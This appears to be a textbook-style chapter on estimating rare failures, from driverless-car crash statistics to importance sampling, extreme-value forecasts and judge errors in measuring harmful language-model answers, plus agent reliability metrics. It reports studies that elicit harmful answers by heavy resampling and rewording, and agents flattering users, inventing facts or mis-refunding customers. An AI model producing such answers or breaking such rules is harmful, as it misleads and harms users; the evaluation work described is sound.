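Instead of trying to list every circumstance, a developer can send cars into ordinary traffic and count the crashes. Each kind of scene then appears about as often as it does in reality. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles this would take. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is a trial, the rule of three gives

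3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that a driverless car's rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

Even very safe fleets will have some crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars must drive to measure a crash rate or prove an improvement.

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
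|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for humans, given a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like that of humans to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a rate 20% lower really is lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The middle row is based on the margin of error for a count of x events, which is about 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. A margin of 20% therefore takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The last row gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a death rate only 5% lower, that distance is 215 billion miles.

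The human baseline has also changed over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. At those rates, the 275 million miles would fall to between 214 and 272 million.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety from deaths and injuries before release.

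### The record so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance there. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages, and include crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
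|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

These differences are much too large to be luck. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation, reached a similar conclusion from older data in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Drivers report only about half of all crashes to the police, while companies must report even minor ones, so the researchers read the company reports and kept only the crashes that a person would probably have reported. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The study relied on Waymo for the mileage, and no other company publishes its mileage.

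One objection is that driverless taxis often travel empty, which can lower the injury rate because fewer people are there to be hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. Empty cars therefore probably don't explain most of the difference.

Dividing the data by city leaves less evidence for each one. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and reports a 100% reduction in each. At human crash rates, the expected numbers were about 10, 3.6 and 1.9. The chance of having none at those rates is about 0.004% in Los Angeles, 3% in Austin and 15% in Atlanta, so the Atlanta record alone can't show that Waymo is safer than human drivers there.

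Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumed no deaths. Understanding AI reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, was thrown into the path of another car and died. If every fatal crash counts, regardless of fault, a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Assigning fault would change the count, but human death rates include crashes of every kind, and fault is often hard to judge. In August 2026, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026), a man died after a car in Dallas struck him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

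The answer may come soon. If driverless cars have 80% fewer deaths per mile than the 2013 human rate, about 580 million miles would be enough to show that they are safer, with the same confidence and at least the same chance of success as in the 11-billion-mile calculation. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so it drove about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027. Kalra and Paddock's estimates of decades and centuries assumed a fleet of 100 cars. Their point about release still holds, since Waymo collected most of this evidence by running the service whose safety was in question.

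More miles of the same kind will not show how the cars perform in other conditions. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven relatively little on freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The mileage also combines many versions of the software, so a fault in the newest version could go unnoticed in a total made up mostly of miles driven by earlier ones.

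## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to observe

ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). If one message in a million led to a dangerous answer, there would be more than 2,500 dangerous answers a day. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million, and many more to measure the rate. Researchers have two main ways to manage with fewer trials. Importance sampling makes the failure artificially common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Extreme-value forecasting measures how close ordinary cases come to failing and extrapolates from the closest ones.

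### Drawing from a substitute

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 times. To estimate this rate with a relative standard error of 10%, a developer needs to see about 100 harmful answers, which takes about a million samples.

With importance sampling, the developer draws answers from a substitute that fails much more often. Let T(x) be the probability that the chatbot, the target, gives answer x, and let S(x) be the probability that the substitute gives it. Then

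failure probability = sum over failures x of T(x) = sum over failures x of S(x) × [T(x)/S(x)].

The developer therefore draws n answers from the substitute, adds up T(x)/S(x) for those that are failures, and divides by n. The ratio T(x)/S(x) is the importance weight used earlier to adapt a hospital's test results to a new clinic. The clinic's patients determined the second distribution in that case, but here the developer can choose it.

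| Answer | Probability from the chatbot | Probability from the substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, kind A | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| Harmful, kind B | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.5 | Not needed |

About 50 of 100 draws from this substitute will be harmful. Each harmful draw has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability. The standard error is 0.00001, or 10% of the estimate. Sampling directly from the chatbot would take about a million draws to reach the same standard error.

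If the target and the substitute are both language models, the developer can calculate the weights exactly. A language model gives a probability for each token it might write next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Small differences therefore build up over a long answer. A substitute that is 5% more likely than the target to write each token of a 100-token answer is about 130 times as likely to write the whole answer.

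### When the substitute misses some failures

The formula is correct on average only if S(x) is above zero for every failure that the target can produce. If the substitute never produces answers of kind B, the estimate leaves them out.

A very small S(x) is almost as bad. Suppose the substitute gives answers of kind A half the time and kind B once in a million times. The weights are now 0.00004 for A and 80 for B. In 9,999 of every 10,000 runs of 100 draws, no answer of kind B appears and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In the remaining run it is about 0.8. The estimates still average out to the true value over many runs, but a developer normally does only one. The developer will probably see an apparent standard error of 10% and no sign that failures are missing.

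Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage and show how much it costs. In their formula,

(standard error / true rate)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + c/r],

where r is the share of the substitute's answers that are failures. The term c measures how far the mix of failures differs between substitute and target, and it is zero if the mix is the same. In the first example c is zero and 100 draws give a standard error of 10%. In the second, c is about 320,000 and the same precision takes 64 million draws, far more than sampling from the chatbot itself. Both substitutes fail half the time, so a high failure rate alone does not make a good substitute. As Yang and colleagues point out, a developer cannot detect the problem from the weights in the sample, because the failures with the largest weights are the least likely to be in it.

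One precaution is to take some of the draws from the target. If one draw in ten comes from it, no weight can exceed 10. This limits how much any single draw can distort the estimate, but a run of 100 draws would still almost certainly contain no answer of kind B.

Liu and colleagues sample from the original model rather than a substitute. The model writes many answers in parallel, and their method pauses at set points to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in a failure. It then copies answers in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weight of each answer so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, two answers that seem more likely to fail, with a combined weight of 0.02, might become ten copies with a weight of 0.002 each. The estimate is correct on average however the developer forms the groups, although poor groups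 make it imprecise. It also remains correct on average if the developer later changes the definition of a failure, whereas a substitute built around the old definition may miss the new failures.

### Simulated drivers and walkers

Engineers used importance sampling long before modern AI. An influential DeepMind paper, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), applied it to trained agents controlling a simulated car that could hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that could fall over. The typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes after training for about 300,000. Ordinary testing would have needed more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of seeing a single fall.

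To choose starting conditions for testing, the researchers needed to know which ones were dangerous, but the finished agent failed too rarely to provide examples. They used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often, to train a network that predicts the probability of failure from a given start. They then sampled starts in proportion to their natural frequency times the square root of the predicted probability. If the predictions are right, this minimises the variance of the estimated failure probability.

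| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, ordinary testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, ordinary testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

An estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. The predictor reduced the testing needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid, but it reduced the testing needed to estimate the rate by factors of only 14 and 34. This reduction was smaller because estimating the rate requires covering all the dangerous starting conditions, whereas finding a failure takes only one.

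The method also helped to choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, 36 never fell in ordinary tests, so those tests could not distinguish between them. With the predictor, the researchers selected a version more than three times as reliable as the typical choice from ordinary testing. The method depends on early and late versions failing in similar ways. If the finished agent has a new weakness, the predictor may rate the starting conditions that expose it as safe, and the estimated failure probability will usually be too low.

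### Mistakes on easy problems

Language models can also fail on particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in simple maths word problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. They counted a version as a failure when most of a model's answers to it were wrong. Failures clustered heavily, and on one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, came from versions containing the fraction 2/7.

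The method starts by picking versions of a problem at random and recording which names and numbers occur in the failures. It picks those more often in the next round, and repeats this ten times. The final estimate uses importance weights to correct for the uneven sampling. In the best case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem with a majority vote over 16 answers, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing. With a vote over four answers, it saved almost nothing on the same problem. A larger vote removes most random slips and leaves the errors that a particular number causes every time, which are easier to target. For most combinations of model and problem, the saving was less than twentyfold, and it was small where errors were spread evenly.

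The estimates showed differences between models that an ordinary test could not reliably detect. On one problem, both models were more than 99.9% accurate, but gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time, or 2.4 times as often. A test with 10,000 items would produce about three failures from gpt-oss-20b and six from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, too few to tell the models apart.

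### Harmful answers from safety-trained models

Chance also affects how a model answers a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. They first collected one answer per request with random sampling turned off, then 10,000 answers per request with it on. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

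| Model | One deterministic answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the share of answers that were harmful. The models are also small and mostly from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

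Angell and colleagues report that the safety ranking of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B depended on how many answers were sampled per request. The models tied on the deterministic answer. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 random answers each, Llama looked safer, giving a harmful answer to 11% of requests compared with 17% for Qwen. The order reversed after 1,000 answers per request, and by 10,000 Llama was clearly worse. Llama therefore seems to have more requests with a very small chance of a harmful answer, while Qwen has more with a moderate chance. Which model is safer in use depends on how often people make such requests.

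To avoid collecting 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues built a version of each model that gives harmful answers more often, and sampled from it instead. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for two milder faults, flattering the user and making up facts, and helped most when the fault was rare.

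The brute-force estimates are a weak check on the method when harmful answers are rare. At a rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers often contains no harmful ones, and the main comparison left out requests for which brute force found none. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested their method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. They used two small models, with about 120 million and about 2.6 billion parameters. For token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The estimates were still rough. With 128 answers per estimate from the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates of events rarer than one in ten million fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged over events. This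 is precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not from one in 200 million.

A precise estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. On the subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries for 11% of requests with the original wording and 61% with the riskiest rewording. A developer needs to know how the probability varies across the prompts that users will send.

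### Forecasting the riskiest query

An evaluation with 1,000 queries will probably miss a query so unusual that only one in 100,000 is as risky. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, forecast how risky that query will be from the riskiest ones in the evaluation. The method has five steps:

1. For each evaluation query, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
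2. Convert p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p). A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, calculate the share of evaluation queries that score at least as high. Fit the straight line ln(share) = a × s + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. Use the line to find the tail quantile Q for n queries, which is the score that only one query in n exceeds.
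5. Convert Q back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q)). This is the forecast for the riskiest of n deployment queries.

For the fourth step, the share of queries above Q is 1/n, so

ln(1/n) = aQ + b
−ln n = aQ + b
Q = −(ln n + b)/a.

Since a is negative, Q rises with n, as it should. (The published formula has a minus sign in front of b, which is a slip.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. If it follows the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of values above s is close to a straight line for large s. Jones and colleagues expect elicitation scores to belong to this family, by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. They do not prove this, but they test whether the forecasts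 work.

Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, the fitted line passes through two points: 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and 0.1% have one of at least 0.001. The scores are −2.22 and −1.93, which gives a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. For 100,000 deployment queries, ln n is 11.5, so

Q = −(11.5 − 22.4)/(−8.0) ≈ −1.36,

which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. The riskiest query in deployment should be about 20 times as likely to draw the behaviour as the riskiest one in the evaluation.

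### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the actual value. They also compared the method with a log-normal fit, which uses all the evaluation queries and assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

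| | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extreme-value forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Increasing the evaluation size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error by about 0.7 powers of ten.

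Underestimating the probability of a failure can lead a developer to release an unsafe model, while overestimating it may only cause a delay or extra checks, so the best estimation method can depend on how bad each error is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways of estimating how often very small language models produce a given token. A method with little bias often did best when errors in both directions were equally bad, but a method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were much worse. Some older methods made the most dangerous underestimate, exactly zero, for the rarest tokens.

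In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues simplified the first step by calculating the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, although it could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, they sampled real answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. They made forecasts only for cases where no query in a preliminary check had produced the keyword in more than half of its answers. The forecasts predicted 75% of the cases in which a query in deployment then exceeded that level.

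Importance sampling can replace the shortcut, since it estimates the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues applied their estimates to the reworded requests, using 30% of the requests to predict the risk from the rest without fitting a line. If a share F of the evaluation requests have a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one request in 1,000 has more than a 10% chance of drawing a harmful answer, 1,000 new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one such request. The predictions were close to the actual results, but this method cannot predict probabilities higher than any in the evaluation, which is the reason for fitting a line.

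### Requests unlike those in the evaluation

Both ways of forecasting assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues split a single collection of queries at random, so they tested how well the method handles more queries, but not different kinds of queries. They suggest taking evaluation queries from past use or a small trial release. Those queries would not cover new uses, or attackers who change their requests after seeing what works. Testing on realistic conversations brings evaluation closer to deployment, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's version of this approach loses resolution when behaviours are rare enough.

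A forecast can fail even when the distribution stays the same, if the evaluation is too small to show the shape of the tail. Suppose that in the worked example, one query in 50,000 belongs to an unusual type that produces the behaviour 90% of the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including one, so the ten points used to fit the line would almost certainly be unchanged, and the forecast maximum for 100,000 queries would still be 2%. But there is an 86% chance that those 100,000 queries include at least one of the unusual type, in which case the true maximum is 90%.

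Relying on so few points is normal in this branch of statistics. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that its estimators use only the small part of the sample that is relevant to the tail. The forecasts are therefore sensitive to which queries happen to be in the evaluation. Jones and colleagues also checked the forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the evaluation. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line a thousand times further than they tested. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes agents so that the method forecasts their worst failures more accurately.

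### Errors by the judge

People cannot read millions of answers, so researchers usually have another AI model, called a judge, decide which ones are failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a formula for the rate that a judge will report. In the terms used earlier for medical tests, it is

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

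If a chatbot gives one harmful answer in 10,000, a million answers will include about 100 harmful ones. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will flag about 90 of these, along with about 1,000 harmless answers. The reported rate is then about 1,090 in a million, 11 times the true rate, even though the judge classifies about 99.9% of the answers correctly. False alarms stay below a tenth of the true rate only if the judge wrongly flags fewer than one harmless answer in 100,000.

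If the developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, the formula can be turned around:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from answers that people have labelled. This works well for common behaviours, but for rare ones it requires an extremely precise estimate of the false-positive rate. In the example, people would have to check about 12 million harmless answers to bring the standard error of the corrected rate down to 10%. Having people review the 1,090 flagged answers takes much less work and removes the false alarms, but it does not find the ten harmful answers that the judge missed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that even when the true rate is as high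 as 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged cases false alarms.

Importance sampling does not avoid this problem, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the target's answers, not how often they are harmful. About half of 100 draws from the good substitute are harmless, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them. Each wrong flag adds 2/100 to the estimate, so a single one raises it from about 0.0001 to about 0.02. Most runs of this size will therefore look right, but the average over all runs is 11 times too high.

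Missed failures can make a system look safer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines AI judges of customer transactions, points out that when a judge reports no failures, this puts no upper limit on the true failure rate unless people have independently labelled some of the data. The rule of three does not help, because it assumes that the tester would notice a failure.

False alarms could also have inflated the results of Angell and colleagues, who used an AI judge and list its mistakes as a limitation. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests, even for a model that never gave any. The judge was probably better than this, since it flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If all of those were false alarms, spread evenly across requests, the false-positive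 rate would be about 2 in 100,000. False alarms at that rate could not fully explain why the judge flagged answers to 74% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, unless Llama's harmless answers are harder to judge.

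## Consistency, confidence and severity of errors

Suppose two AI agents each complete 80% of a company's tasks on average. The first always completes the same 80% and always fails the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. Both would score about 80% on a test that runs each task once, so the score would not distinguish them.

Outcome consistency measures the difference. If p is an agent's chance of completing a particular task, then

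outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)².

Results vary most when p is ½, where the variance p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of ¼. The expression (2p − 1)² equals 1 − p(1 − p)/¼, so it is 1 for a task that always has the same outcome and 0 for one whose two outcomes are equally likely.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
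| Chance of completing a random task five times in a row | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of completing it at least once in five tries | 80% | 99.97% |

The steady agent is usually easier to manage, because a developer can find the tasks it fails and fix them or send them to a person. The erratic agent is better if someone can check each result and run the task again. Even without a check, taking the majority of five yes-or-no answers would raise its accuracy to 94%, while voting would not improve the steady agent's accuracy. But running a task again doesn't undo a deleted file or a payment to the wrong account. An airline's agent that approves a refund in three tries out of five also treats identical customers differently.

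An agent that fails every task has a perfect outcome consistency of 1, so the measure is of little use without accuracy. An agent with accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², and it has exactly this minimum when its chance of success is the same on every task. The erratic agent is therefore as inconsistent as an agent with 80% accuracy can be. The minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%.

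### Twelve measures of an agent

Rabanser and colleagues released the first version of their study of AI agents in February 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, later that year. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics to measure them.

| Dimension | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Repeat each task and compare the runs |
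| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the change by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | Have an AI judge read the record of each run |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. Earlier work had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 tasks, so the study used the other 26.

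Each agent ran every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off random sampling, which left only variation from sources such as rounding and server load. They also had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Five runs tend to overstate an agent's consistency, because a few results can agree by chance. The expected score is the true consistency plus a fifth of the gap between it and 1, so the erratic agent would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. The measured differences between agents also shrink by a fifth.

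### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

Outcome consistency was low for all models, and newer models were not reliably better on both benchmarks. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

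Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, with scores close to the maximum. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, mainly on GAIA, where several of the leading models lost a good deal of accuracy. On τ-bench, most of them lost little. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because the airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that misreads a research question in GAIA can spend many steps searching the web for the wrong thing.

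Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, clearly improved in recent models, and so did compliance with rules. The most capable model from each company had the highest compliance. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and severe violations were rare.

These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software, and could differ with other software. The AI judge can also make mistakes. On τ-bench, a single task accounts for almost four percentage points of compliance, so small differences between models there are not very informative. Turning off random sampling may also have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

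Errors in a benchmark can distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and reports high confidence looks overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found that predictability improved the most when they moved from the full τ-bench to the 26 checked tasks, while consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

### Weighing errors by severity

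To allow for the seriousness of errors, Rabanser and colleagues give a violation a weight of 0.25 if it is low in severity, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. They take the worst violation in each task and calculate

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight in those tasks).

Suppose one agent commits a minor violation, weighted 0.25, in 8% of its tasks, and another commits a severe violation, weighted 1, in 2%. Both have a safety score of 0.98, since 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. They are equally safe only if a severe violation is four times as bad as a minor one. If it is 100 times as bad, the second agent does 25 times as much harm.

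The cutoff between categories also affects the weighting. The judge's instructions place exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale and destruction of data at 8.5 or more. The researchers count scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. A task in which an agent leaks a customer's data therefore weighs half as much as one in which it wipes a database, though a bank might well consider the leak more serious.

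No set of weights suits every use, so the frequency and severity of violations should be published separately, as they are in the study. The study also leaves safety out of the overall reliability score, because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster.

### Does capability bring reliability with it?

One objection to all these metrics is that they will become redundant if developers keep raising accuracy, because a model that completes every task is perfectly consistent and can correctly report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model with perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that developers keep writing harder benchmarks.

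The objection has some force for consistency well before accuracy reaches 100%. Consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)², which is 0.96 at 99% accuracy and leaves little room for erratic behaviour. Rising accuracy may even be why the gains in consistency have been modest. An agent whose chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50% falls from 0.64 to 0 in outcome consistency, and returns to 0.64 only at 90%. Some models in the study were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time. Such repeated failure could also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

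The objection is much weaker for the other dimensions. Accuracy of 99% puts no limit on how bad the remaining 1% of results are. Even perfect accuracy on a benchmark would not guarantee the same accuracy on reworded instructions. It also would not guarantee compliance, since an agent can issue the correct refund without checking the customer's identity.

### Easy questions, sixteen answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the most capable models are consistent on easy questions, using a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. In one question, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. In another, it must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

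The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers. The researchers tested 18 models without web search or other tools.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right and solved every family at least once, but on average they passed only 85.8% of families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of single answers right and 92.4% of families passed. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

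Some of the drop is arithmetic, because any score falls when all 16 answers must be right. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, a model with 96% accuracy would pass 52% of families and one with 98% would pass 72%. The leading models passed many more families than that, so their errors must cluster in a minority of families.

The family score also doesn't distinguish between giving different answers to the same prompt and failing one variant of a question every time. A model that always failed one variant in each of ten families, and made no other mistakes, would get 98.2% of single answers right and pass 92.6% of families. Those figures are very close to Astra's, but this model would be perfectly consistent from run to run. Separating the two faults requires a score for repeated answers to each prompt, which the benchmark's design also allows.

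Rojas (2026) overstates the problem in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* by writing that the best model still gets roughly one easy question in thirteen wrong. The figure is the share of question families the model failed, and passing a family takes 16 right answers. The questions are also not typical easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. People found some of them tricky too, and human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

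In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of errors, and miscounted objects 23%. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, so the choice of questions explains some of this concentration. More reasoning time helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols.

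### Calibration and discrimination

An unreliable system is easier to use if its confidence shows when to check the answer. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, for example if 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. It discriminates if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

To measure calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence and calculate

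calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

They measure discrimination with AUC, as in the chest X-ray studies. Here AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Two hypothetical assistants each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. One always reports 80% confidence. The other reports 99% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong.

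| | Always reports 80% | Reports 99% if right, 90% if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 18.8 points |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average squared error of confidence | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| Accuracy on the 80 most confident answers | 80% on average | 100% |

The first assistant is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't show which answers to check. The second is badly overconfident, but a user can remove every mistake by rejecting answers with confidence below 95%. A developer with some labelled answers could also correct the second assistant's figures by relabelling 90% as 0% and 99% as 100%, whereas relabelling would not show which of the first assistant's answers are wrong.

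The Brier score, the average squared error, is meant to capture both calibration and discrimination, and it is almost the same for the two assistants. Rabanser and colleagues use only this score (subtracted from 1) for predictability in their overall measure, so their separate results for calibration and discrimination are more informative. Calibration improved in recent models on both GAIA and τ-bench, and was generally best in Anthropic's Claude models, although agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models, which had become better at estimating their overall success rate but not at predicting which tasks they would fail.

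### Confidence after a shift

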